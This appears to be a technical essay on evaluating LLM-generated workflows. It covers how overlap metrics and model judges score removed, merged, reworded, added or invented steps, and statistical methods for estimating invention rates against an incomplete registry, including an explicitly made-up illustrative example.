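Wang and colleagues tested STED by altering JSON records and measuring how far the score fell. The same approach works for any metric that compares an output with a reference answer. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied it to metrics for ordinary text, and *WORKFLOWPERTURB* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applied it to workflows.

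The workflow study grew out of LLexus, a Microsoft system that turns written troubleshooting guides into workflows for handling incidents. An engineer approves each workflow, but a rerun, a newer model or a changed prompt can produce a quite different one. Someone then has to decide whether the new version is still good enough. The team found metric scores little help because nobody knew whether a drop from 0.90 to 0.84 meant a harmless rewording or a missing step.

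Kanda and colleagues started with 4,973 correct workflows of at least five steps from the WorFBench benchmark. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WorFBench, which was built from how-to guides, simulated household tasks and tool-use data. The steps are plain descriptions, such as "take kettle from where it was found". Language models, mainly GPT-4o, then removed, merged or reworded 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps, which gave nine variants of each workflow and 44,757 in total.

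The number of changed steps is rounded up, so the median workflow, which has six steps, loses one, two or three of them. The researchers read 90 variants and found one faulty merge. All 30 reworded variants they read kept their meaning, but a sample that small can't rule out a fault rate of up to about 10%.

### How to compute the scores

Chain F1 and Graph F1 come from WorFBench. Kanda and colleagues compute Chain F1 as follows:

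1. A sentence encoder converts each step description into a vector.
2. An algorithm pairs generated steps with reference steps, one to one, so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.)
3. Pairs with a similarity below 0.8 do not count as matches.
4. The program lists the reference position of each matched step in the order the model wrote them, and finds the longest series of positions that only increases.

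If that series has $\ell$ steps, and $|G|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of generated and reference steps, then

$$\text{Chain }F_1=\frac{2\ell}{|G|+|R|}.$$

Suppose the reference is a longer version of the helpdesk workflow: look up the incident, read its status, find its owner, write a summary, post the summary to Slack and add a note to the incident. A model that finds the owner before reading the status produces the positions 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, 6. The longest increasing subsequence has five steps, so Chain F1 is 10/12, or 0.83. The swap is harmless, since neither step depends on the other. Qiao and colleagues allow for this by comparing the output with up to 20 valid orders. Kanda and colleagues use only the reference's own order, which is safe for workflows with a single valid order.

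Graph F1 also checks the links between steps. It starts from the same matches and drops any step whose neighbours among the matched steps differ between the two workflows. It repeats this until no more steps drop out. The number of remaining steps then replaces $\ell$ in the formula.

Kendall's tau looks only at order. Among $n$ matched steps there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If $C$ pairs are in the same order as in the reference and $D$ are in the opposite order,

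$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

In the example, 14 of the 15 pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is 13/15, or 0.87.

BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed for tasks like translation, compares tokens by meaning. If $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the vectors of the tokens in the reference text $x$ and the generated text $y$, all scaled to length 1, then

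$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i\max_j x_i\cdot y_j,\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j\max_i x_i\cdot y_j,$$

and the score is their F1. Even unrelated sentences get fairly high values, so Kanda and colleagues rescale the score with $(F_1-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average for random pairs of sentences. They compare the first generated step with the first reference step, the second with the second, and so on until the shorter workflow ends.

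BLEU and GLEU, two older metrics, join all the steps into one text and count the words and short phrases it shares with the reference text.

The model judge, GPT-4o, receives the task, both workflows and a scale from 0 to 5. It has to list missing, extra and reordered steps before giving a score. A 5 means a perfect match, and a 4 means one minor step is missing. A 3 means there is one extra or missing step that isn't critical, and a 2 means several key steps are missing or wrong ones were added. The final score is the average of three calls, divided by 5.

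### What each kind of damage did

The table gives average scores at 10%, 30% and 50% damage. The first row is the score that Kanda and colleagues consider ideal.

| Metric | Steps removed | Steps merged | Steps reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.90 → 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.90 → 0.70 → 0.50 | 1 → 1 → 1 |
| Graph F1 | 0.90 → 0.76 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.66 → 0.45 | 0.97 → 0.91 → 0.85 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.81 → 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.74 → 0.46 → 0.17 | 1.00 → 0.99 → 0.99 |
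| BLEU | 0.79 → 0.52 → 0.29 | 0.87 → 0.71 → 0.51 | 0.85 → 0.66 → 0.50 |
| GLEU | 0.80 → 0.58 → 0.42 | 0.86 → 0.70 → 0.53 | 0.86 → 0.67 → 0.52 |
| BERTScore | 0.81 → 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.41 → 0.36 → 0.32 | 0.94 → 0.86 → 0.79 |
| Model judge | 0.64 → 0.36 → 0.32 | 0.65 → 0.41 → 0.37 | 0.98 → 0.99 → 0.99 |

The averages for Chain F1 are within 0.01 of those for Graph F1. Both fall steadily as steps are removed, largely because of how F1 is calculated. If every remaining step matches itself, removing $d$ of $n$ steps gives a Chain F1 of $2(n-d)/(2n-d)$. For a six-step workflow, removing one, two or three steps gives 0.91, 0.80 or 0.67. The formula gives every step the same weight, so leaving out the step that posts the message lowers the score no more than leaving out the note. The ideal scores also weight every step equally, and the researchers did not run the workflows to see which missing steps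 mattered.

Rewording should leave Graph F1 at 1.0, because the steps and links stay the same. But it lowered the score in 19.6%, 42.5% and 59.2% of variants at the three levels, because some reworded steps fell below the 0.8 similarity threshold and were no longer matched. Workflows with half their steps reworded scored 0.85 on average, lower than the 0.90 for workflows with 10% of their steps missing. Qiao and colleagues used the same encoder with a threshold of 0.6, which would match more of the reworded steps but also produce more false matches. Kanda and colleagues did not test other thresholds.

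BLEU penalizes rewording even more. A workflow with half its steps harmlessly reworded scores 0.50, about the same as one with 30% of its steps missing (0.52).

BERTScore changes little with further damage, and rises slightly when the share of removed steps goes from 30% to 50%. This is because steps are matched by position, and any without a counterpart are left out of the score. Removing more steps leaves fewer to compare, and the earliest ones are the least likely to have shifted. Matching by position probably also explains the low scores for merged steps, since merging two early steps moves every later one. BERTScore can be insensitive even without this problem. In *CTest-Metric* (2026), a study of metrics for radiology reports, it fell by only 0.02 when the researchers inserted errors, the smallest change of any metric they tested.

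The judge handled rewording correctly but barely distinguished 30% removal from 50%. This is because workflows missing two or three key steps both fit its scale's description of a 2, which converts to 0.4.

The values for Kendall's tau do not fit the published formula. Removing steps does not reorder the others, so tau should stay at 1. The reported averages are close to the share of steps that remain, so the code probably includes an unpublished penalty for missing steps. The Graph F1 values are also puzzling, because removing a step from the middle of a chain links its two neighbours, which are not linked in the reference, so Graph F1 should often be lower than Chain F1. Anyone who reuses these metrics should check the code as well as the formulas.

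### The alerts and their errors

Kanda and colleagues suggest three alerts: Graph or Chain F1 below 0.75 for missing steps, Kendall's tau below 0.65 for merged steps, and BLEU or GLEU below 0.70 for rewording. They chose these thresholds from the average scores, then measured how often each alert fired on individual workflows.

| Alert | Damage | Fired at 10% | Fired at 30% | Fired at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
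| Graph/Chain F1 < 0.75 | Removed | 2.9% | 58.4% | 99.7% |
| Graph/Chain F1 < 0.75 | Reworded | 1.6% | 9.8% | 21.5% |
| Kendall's tau < 0.65 | Merged | 21.0% | 89.7% | 100% |
| BLEU/GLEU < 0.70 | Reworded | 4.3% | 58.8% | 91.8% |

The first alert missed 41.6% of workflows that had lost 30% of their steps and gave a false alarm on 21.5% of workflows in which half the steps had been harmlessly reworded. The BLEU alert is hard to justify as a safety check, since the rewording it is meant to detect is harmless. The paper suggests also requiring a low BERTScore, which would reduce the false alarms.

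Kanda and colleagues attribute the missed removals to the threshold being close to the average score at 30%, so that many workflows fall on either side of it. The Chain F1 formula shows which workflows those are.

| Steps in the reference | Steps removed at "30%" | Chain F1 | Below 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.750 | On the line |
| 6 | 2 | 0.800 | No |
| 7 | 3 | 0.727 | Yes |
| 8 | 3 | 0.769 | No |
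| 9 | 3 | 0.800 | No |

A five-step workflow scores exactly 0.75, so a rounding error can decide whether the alert fires. If the remaining steps all match, the alert fires only when more than 40% of the steps are missing, so no workflow with eight or more steps triggers it at this level, however important the missing steps are. The miss rate therefore depends mostly on the lengths of the workflows in the benchmark, and a team with longer workflows would miss more.

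### When the model adds steps

According to the paper, its tests do not cover added steps or wrong tool choices, which matter most for counting invented elements. The formulas still show how an added step would be scored.

Suppose a model writes all $n$ reference steps in the right order, plus $k$ extra steps that match nothing. Then $\ell=n$ and $|G|=n+k$, so

$$\text{Chain }F_1=\frac{2n}{2n+k}.$$

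For the six-step helpdesk workflow this is $12/(12+k)$.

| Extra steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain F1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Below 0.75? | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The alert fires only at the fifth extra step. For a reference workflow of any length, it fires only when the number of extra steps exceeds two thirds of the number of steps in the reference.

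Like the simpler overlap scores, Chain F1 gives the same penalty to an invented step and to a real step that the annotator did not list. The score also falls to 0.92 if the model adds a check that the incident isn't confidential before posting it to Slack. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) likewise treats generated steps that match no human step as "redundant or irrelevant".

The position of the extra step affects some metrics but not others. The table shows the published formulas applied to the six-step workflow with one unmatched step.

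| Metric | Extra step at the end | Extra step in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Chain F1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Graph F1 | 0.92 | 0.77 or 0.62 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 1 |
| BERTScore | 1 | Lower, because later steps shift |

Graph F1 has two possible values when the extra step is in the middle, because it separates two neighbours. If the program drops them one at a time, removing the first resolves the mismatch and leaves five steps. Dropping both at once leaves only four, and the alert fires.

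An invented step can cost nothing at all if it replaces a reference step and has similar wording. Suppose the model writes "send the summary through the Slack relay" instead of "post the summary to Slack", and the platform has no such relay. If the similarity is at least 0.8, the program counts a match and Chain F1 is 1. (If the model writes both steps, only one can match, so the other still counts as extra.)

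Similarity scores this high are common even when the meaning changes. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check that uses cosine similarity to decide whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. All 56 edits that broke the meaning scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, so all of them would pass a threshold of 0.8. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608. Frias used a different encoder and small sets of examples, so the figures may not carry over to workflows. But other encoders share this weakness. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, tested 60 encoders. Most of those trained on every available kind of sentence pair rated a sentence as closer to its negation than to a version with one word replaced by a synonym.

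The judge reads the added steps, so in principle it could distinguish useful steps from pointless ones. However, its scale gives at most a 3 to a workflow with an extra step, and a 4 to one that lacks a minor step. A model that adds the confidentiality check would score lower than one that omits the note. The judge also has no registry, so it cannot verify that a plausible step exists.

### How an added-step test could run

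A test with added steps could use the same method as the tests with removed steps, but most WorFBench workflows would not suit it. About 86% come from how-to guides and simulated household tasks, which have no list of a company's real steps to check against. The test needs approved workflows from a platform with a complete registry and a safe place to run them.

For each workflow, the researchers would make three versions that differ only in the added step:

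| Added step | Example | How to confirm the label | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Archive the summary in a Slack ledger that does not exist | Search the customer's registry | Flag as invented |
| Real but unneeded | Look up the office address | Search the registry, then ask an expert | Flag as unneeded, not as invented |
| Real and useful | Check that the incident isn't confidential | Search the registry, run the workflow and ask an expert | Do not flag |

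An expert on the platform should choose the useful steps, because a language model might label a pointless step as useful. A second expert should check each one without knowing its intended label. The test should place each added step at the start, middle and end of the workflow in turn, since position alone changes Graph F1 and BERTScore. It should also include invented steps that replace a reference step and are worded similarly to it.

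Designs for parts of this already exist. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines one edit that inserts a made-up tool call and another that repeats existing steps, but reports no results for them. Neither edit adds a useful step, so a judge that objected to every extra step would pass both tests. *DRFLOW* (2026), a benchmark for predicting workflows, scores overlap with the reference separately from whether the cited evidence supports each step, so a useful step that the reference lacks could lose points for overlap but not for support.

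The results should compare each altered workflow with its original, because a judge that flags everything also catches every invention. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, demonstrated this with simulated customer-support runs, each with one deliberate fault. One judge was given only the customer's request and the final reply, so it could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with four such types of fault, and it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the percentage of correct runs flagged from the percentage of faulty runs flagged, which gives zero here.

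An added-step test should also subtract the share of workflows a metric flags when the added step is useful from the share it flags when the step is invented. For Chain F1, the difference will be zero whenever neither step matches the reference. For a registry lookup, it should be close to 100 percentage points.

A model judge's performance is harder to predict. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it caught all 50 runs in which the agent had looked up an invented product code and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. But the judge could see that those lookups had failed, and a workflow that nobody has run contains no such clue. The judge did much worse on invented promises in the final reply, where no tool had returned an error. It always caught one of the four promises but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

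## Designing an evaluation that separates invented from valid but unseen content

Without failed lookups like those that helped Mohammadi's judge, an evaluator has to check the elements directly. For each one that does not match the reference answer, the evaluator can take these steps:

1. Look up the name in the customer's own registry, as it stood when the model generated the output. If the name was not there, label the element invented.
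2. If the name was there, find out whether it serves the request, by running the output in a test environment or asking someone who knows the platform. Label the element a valid alternative if it does and a wrong choice if it doesn't.
3. If either check is inconclusive, label the element unknown and record which check failed.

The evaluator should do the lookup right after generation and save the response with its date. Checking older outputs requires knowing when each element was created, as in Churilov's recheck of package names, and preferably when it was deleted, so that steps that have since been removed don't count as invented.

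Elements that match the reference answer also need to be looked up in the registry, because an old reference may contain a step that no longer exists. The evaluator checks a value such as an incident number against the request or document it should have come from, not against a registry.

| Label | Evidence | Example from the Slack request |
|---|---|---|
| Match | In the reference answer and the registry | `look_up_record` |
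| Valid alternative | In the registry, serves the request | `notify_helpdesk` |
| Wrong choice | In the registry, does not serve the request | `post_teams_message` |
| Invented | Not in the registry at generation time | `post_to_slack` |
| Unknown | A check failed or gave conflicting results | A step with no creation date |

Other studies define inventions differently. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) counts nonexistent libraries, functions and parameters as hallucinations, along with real functions that receive the wrong type of data. Under the labels above, a wrong data type would be a misuse of a real function, so the paper's hallucination rate would not be comparable to an invention rate based on those labels.

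Search researchers have the same difficulty with documents that nobody has judged. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) lists three options, all with drawbacks: treat these documents as irrelevant, leave them out, or report a range. Suppose that of 1,000 elements, 40 are invented and 100 are unverified. Counting the unverified elements as invented gives a rate of 14%, and leaving them out gives 4.4%. The range is 4%, if all 100 are valid, to 14%, if none are. Reporting the range is the most honest option because it shows that the evaluator has more checking to do.

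An invention rate is easy to misread alone, so an evaluator should report several figures together:

| Figure | Reason to report it |
|---|---|
| Inventions at the mention, name and output level, with counts | The three rates can differ severalfold |
| Wrong choices | A model can avoid inventions by writing familiar names that don't fit |
| Valid alternatives | They show how much the reference answers leave out |
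| Unknowns | They determine the range for the invention rate |
| Unparsed outputs, refusals and placeholders | They offer few or no names to check |
| Outputs that do the job | A workflow can fail without any invention |

### Four test conditions

These figures show how often a model invents names but not why. To find out, an evaluator can vary whether the item a request needs is in the model's training data and whether it is in the registry.

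| Training data | Registry | Example | Right behaviour | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | `send_slack_message`, with Slack installed | Use it | The model misread the request or can't build the workflow |
| No | Yes | `book_loaner_laptop`, which staff built last week | Find it and use it | The model relies on memory, or the retriever did not suggest the step |
| Yes | No longer | `send_slack_message`, after an administrator removed it | Use a current alternative, or say that none exists | The model trusts memory over the registry |
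| No | No | A step that opens the car park gate | Say that no such step exists | The model fills gaps with made-up or unsuitable steps |

The second condition also tests whether the evaluator's registry snapshot is current. If the checker labels `book_loaner_laptop` as invented, the snapshot is out of date. The fourth condition resembles Yin and colleagues' tests in which they removed the needed tool.

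On a test installation, the evaluator can use the same kind of request for the first and third conditions and remove the step for half of them. The second and fourth conditions can also share requests, with the new step present for half. Any difference within a pair then comes from the registry, not from harder requests.

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, but they can be certain that it doesn't contain a step created on the day of the test. For public code, *NovelAPIBench* (2026) starts with functions that a library introduced or changed after a chosen release, then keeps only tasks that the model fails without extra information. An evaluator counting inventions should use only the newly introduced functions, since a changed function can keep its familiar name. Some of the failures used to select tasks happen by chance, so the model will pass a few of those tasks on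 a second attempt even without help. The evaluator should therefore run the no-help condition again and compare the results obtained with documentation against that second run.

*NovelAPIBench* also separates what a model might need to know about a function: its name and parameters, usage examples, an explanation and the source code. If supplying the name alone stops the inventions but the tasks still fail, the model needs to learn how to use the function. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a gain of up to 13.5% from retrieved documentation on Rust functions that the model had not seen, but notes that models do not always follow it.

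For the third condition, the item must have been removed, not just deprecated, since deprecated functions often still work. *When LLMs Lag Behind* cites earlier tests on eight Python libraries in which models used deprecated functions at rates of 25% to 38%, but those rates don't measure invention.

An older version of a library can also create this condition, because it lacks names that later became common. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a benchmark of version-specific Python tasks, includes a task that needs a Bessel function, a standard function in physics. Recent versions of PyTorch provide it as `torch.special.i0`. In versions that predate the `torch.special` module, that name is an invention, and the program has to use `scipy.special.i0` from another library. A coding assistant failed this task even though it could search the internet.

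Some systems correct outdated names after the model has written them. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes ReplaceAPI, a tool that swaps a deprecated call for its replacement and lets the model continue from there. The model's outdated knowledge remains, so an evaluation should state whether its reported rates describe the model's own output or the corrected version.

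### Knowledge graphs: true facts missing from the list

Researchers who evaluate knowledge graphs have studied incomplete answer lists for years. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as one from the 1956 Summer Olympics to swimming. To test a model that predicts missing links, researchers hide some known facts and see how highly the model ranks them. Under the closed-world assumption, any link missing from the graph is false, while under the open-world assumption it may be true.

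*Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (Yang, Lin and Zhang, 2022) describes a model that had to name the sports at the 1956 Summer Olympics. The answer list contained only swimming and sailing. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by each listed answer's rank, ignoring any other listed answers ranked above it. Both sports ranked fifth, so the model scored 20%. But the four sports ranked above them (water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping) were also at the Games. After the researchers added these and two other missing sports to the list, the score rose to 82%.

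The penalty grows as models improve, because a better model finds more true facts that the list lacks. If a query has $N$ true answers, the list lacks a share $\beta$ of them, and the model recognises a share $\ell$, then

$$\text{MRR}\approx\frac{\ln\ell+\ln\beta+\ln(N+2)+0.577}{\beta(N+1)}.$$

With 43 true answers and 35% of them missing, a model that recognises 70% of the answers scores about 0.19, and a perfect model scores about 0.22. Differences this small are hard to detect. Yang and colleagues calculate that a test would need at least 1,140 queries to keep the chance of ranking two models wrongly at 5% if their $\ell$ differs by five percentage points, and 28,500 if it differs by one.

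Adding more queries does not remove the bias if the gaps in the list favour one model, for example because a similar model helped to complete the graph. Similarly, a registry snapshot without custom steps penalises the model that uses them best, however many workflows the evaluator tests.

Yang and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial family tree with 192,532 facts, because no real graph is known to be complete. Some stronger models did score lower than weaker ones when facts were missing. The formula assumes that a model sorts answers into right and wrong and ranks them at random within each group. They admit this assumption may be too idealised.

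*Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) proposes a more flexible score and reports that it better preserves models' relative performance when facts are missing. This helps someone choose between models, but it does not estimate how many of a model's unlisted answers are false, which an invention rate requires.

### Search engines: judging what the systems return

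Search evaluations also depend on incomplete lists, because nobody can read every document for every query. The Text REtrieval Conferences (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations, introduced pooling. The organisers collect the top results from many search systems, people judge each document, and everything outside this pool counts as irrelevant.

In 1999, the TREC-8 collection pooled the top 100 results from 71 sets of search results. People judged 86,830 documents for 50 topics, from a collection of about 525,000. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested whether those judgements were still fair to newer systems. They pooled results from five new systems, three of them neural, and from 52 old sets of results that had not contributed to the first pool. This produced 3,842 unjudged documents, of which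 only 158 (4.1%) were relevant. Adding these judgements barely changed the ranking of the systems (Kendall's tau above 0.99).

This result does not justify counting unlisted workflow steps as wrong. The assumption was right for 96% of the new documents because most documents are irrelevant to a given topic. A model generates steps that seem to fit the request, so an unlisted step is much more likely to be useful than an unjudged document is to be relevant. Pooling also fails when many documents are relevant. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) report in *Too many Relevants* that, for a larger collection from 2021, the judges ran out of budget before finding an adequate sample of the relevant documents, and the collection could not be reused to evaluate new systems.

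A ranking of systems can also be reliable when the list of known relevant documents is very incomplete. Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, found that early TREC results ranked systems reliably but overestimated recall, because many relevant documents had probably not been found. In the TREC-8 study, removing about a fifth of the known relevant documents barely changed the rankings, with a tau of at least 0.98.

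The gaps may not be random, either. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) showed in *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections* that pools too small for the collection favour documents containing words from the topic's title. Reference workflows could have a similar bias if annotators find steps by searching for words in the request. For a request that mentions Slack, they would find `send_slack_message` but probably miss `notify_helpdesk`.

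The evaluator can pool the distinct names from all models, check each one once and reuse the verdict. Adding a model then requires checking only the names not already in the pool. Pooling suits invention counts better than it suits search, because a name that no model generated cannot be an invention. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) applies pooling to search by having a language model judge every document that any system returns.

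Whether a name exists depends only on the registry and the date, but whether a step is useful also depends on the request, so the evaluator has to store usefulness verdicts separately for each request. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) points out that later judges may have different standards from earlier ones. Having later judges rejudge some old items would reveal any difference.

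### Correcting for an incomplete registry

Sometimes the evaluator has only an old snapshot and can't check every name missing from it. The evaluator can still correct for this if they know roughly how many real names the snapshot lacks.

Let $h$ be the true share of elements that are invented, $u$ the share that the evaluator did not find in the snapshot, and $m$ the chance that a real element is missing from it. The elements not found include all the invented ones and a share $m$ of the real ones:

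$$u=h+(1-h)m.$$

Solving for $h$ gives

$$h=\frac{u-m}{1-m}.$$

If 6% of elements are not in the snapshot and it lacks 2% of real ones, the invented share is 0.04/0.98, or 4.1%.

This is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which corrects any yes-or-no test with known error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general version in the same way:

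$$h=\frac{u+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1},$$

where $q_1$, the sensitivity, is the share of invented elements that the test flags, and $q_0$, the specificity, is the share of real elements that it does not flag. For the registry check, $q_1=1$ and $q_0=1-m$.

The simple formula assumes that nobody registered an invented name before the evaluator copied the registry. If 5% of invented names were registered by then and so pass the check, $q_1$ is 0.95 and the estimate rises from 4.1% to 4.3%.

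The formula also requires the right $m$, the share of real elements in the model's output that the snapshot lacks. A snapshot might lack 30% of a platform's steps but only 2% of the real steps in generated workflows, because most workflows use common ones. $m$ can also differ between customers and between models. If one model uses more custom steps than another, more of its real steps will be missing from the snapshot, so using the same $m$ for both would overstate its invention rate relative to the other's. If $u$ is lower than $m$, the formula gives a negative share, a sign that $m$ is too high for these outputs or that the sample is too small.

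To estimate $m$, the evaluator can look up elements known to be real, such as steps from generated workflows that ran successfully, in the snapshot. If 6 of 300 are missing, the estimate of $m$ is 2%, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. If $u$ is 6%, the corrected share could range from 1.8% to 5.1%, before allowing for uncertainty in $u$.

It is often better to check a random sample of the names missing from the snapshot. If 68% of the sample is invented, the estimated invented share is 68% of 6%, which is again 4.1%. This method does not need $m$ and checks only the doubtful names. The correction is mainly useful for old outputs, when the customer's registry is no longer available.

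### Sampling error

A rate from a few hundred outputs needs an interval. Elements in the same output are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a request may invent three steps at once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such data. For $n$ elements, with $s_i=1$ if element $i$ is invented and 0 otherwise, and an average of $\bar s$, the clustered standard error is approximately

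$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2},$$

where each cluster $c$ is one output. The formula adds up the deviations within each output before squaring them, so inventions that occur together increase the error. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered error about three times the ordinary one. The number of outputs should therefore appear next to the number of elements. If the model answers each request several times, the request should be the cluster.

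The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Clustered standard errors also failed on small samples, while a Bayesian model of the clusters worked well.

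The output-level rate is simpler. If outputs are independent, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For $k$ outputs with an invention out of $n$, and $z=1.96$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{k+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\pm\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

When an evaluator finds no inventions, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the rate were certainly zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive a proper upper limit for drug trials with no side effects. If the true rate is $\pi$, the chance of seeing no events in $n$ independent trials is $(1-\pi)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

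$$\pi=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With no inventions in 200 outputs, the output-level rate could still be 1.5%. Showing that it is below 0.5% would take about 600 outputs. Using the number of elements as $n$ would be wrong unless the elements were independent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. An evaluator should ask the same about inventions, since a check that misses SQLite's silent errors will report zero invented columns however many queries it covers.

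### Correcting a model judge

A language model can judge the usefulness of far more steps than an expert can, but its mistakes bias the measured share of useful steps. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For example, if half the steps are useful, a judge that accepts 90% of useful steps and rejects 70% of useless ones will accept 60% overall, which the estimator corrects to 50%.

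The correction depends on the judge's error rates staying the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as $J=q_0+q_1-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, and using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model before trusting any correction.

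*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports how well GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94, so $J$ was 0.84. To calculate the interval, the researchers repeatedly resampled whole papers, because comments on the same paper are related, and also varied the judge's error rates.

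Prediction-powered inference, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, is another way to correct a judge. An expert labels a random sample of $n$ steps, and the judge labels those and $N$ others. If $f$ is the judge's label and $y$ the expert's, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y_i).$$

The second term is the judge's average error on the expert's sample. The 95% interval is

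$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where the two variances are those of the judge's errors and of its labels. It is narrower than an interval from the expert's labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough and $N$ is large. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that reduces the judge's influence when its labels don't help.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the outputs under test, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator is not, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both. Prediction-powered inference is safer when an evaluator can label a random sample of each model's own outputs, because this avoids the bias and doesn't require assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

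### An illustrative evaluation of 200 workflows

The numbers in this example are made up. An evaluator tests a workflow generator on 200 different requests, 50 for each of the four conditions. Constrained decoding ensures that every output parses. Each workflow has four steps, counting placeholders, so there are 800 steps in total.

Of the 800 steps, 616 match the reference answers and are in the registry. The other 184 do not match, and 48 of them, or 6% of all steps, are missing from last month's snapshot. If the snapshot lacks 2% of real steps, the corrected rate of invention is 4.1%, or about 33 steps. The customer's live registry, which includes creation and deletion dates, shows that 31 of the 48 are invented and 14 are real. The other three remain unknown because their creation dates are missing.

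The evaluator now has 150 real steps that the reference answers lack. An expert labels a random 50 and finds 30 useful (60%), while the judge labels 33 of the same 50 useful. The judge accepted four steps that the expert rejected and rejected one that the expert accepted, so it overstates the share by six points. It also labels 68 of the other 100 useful. The prediction-powered estimate is therefore 68% − 6% = 62%, give or take 13 points. The expert's labels alone give 60%, give or take 14. Using the judge narrows the margin by only about one point because 100 extra steps are too few. With thousands, the margin would have fallen to about 9 points. The expert therefore labels the other 100 steps too.

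| Label | Steps | Share of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 616 | 77.0% |
| Valid alternative | 92 | 11.5% |
| Wrong choice | 58 | 7.3% |
| Invented | 31 | 3.9% |
| Unknown | 3 | 0.4% |

An evaluator who treated every mismatch as an invention would have reported 23%, about six times the true rate.

The 31 invented steps occur in 20 workflows, of which 12 have one invented step, five have two and three have three. The ordinary 95% interval for the mention-level rate is 2.5% to 5.2%, and the clustered interval is 2.1% to 5.7%. The output-level rate is 10%, with a Wilson interval of 6.6% to 14.9%. The steps use 120 distinct names, of which 15 are invented, so the name-level rate is 12.5%. The unknown steps are in three other workflows and have three different names. If they were all invented, the mention-level rate would be 4.3%, the output-level rate 11.5% and the name-level rate 15%.

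The next table counts each workflow once, in the first column that applies.

| Needed item | Invented step | Unknown step | Real but wrong step | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training data and registry | 0 | 0 | 6 | 44 |
| In registry only | 3 | 2 | 14 | 31 |
| In training data, since removed | 8 | 1 | 11 | 30 |
| In neither | 9 | 0 | 18 | 23 |

When the needed step is new, the generator picks an unsuitable real step more often than it invents one, so the evaluator should first check whether the retriever suggested the new step. The evaluator should also check whether the eight inventions in the third row use the removed names. If they do, the model is relying on outdated knowledge, and the system could block those names.

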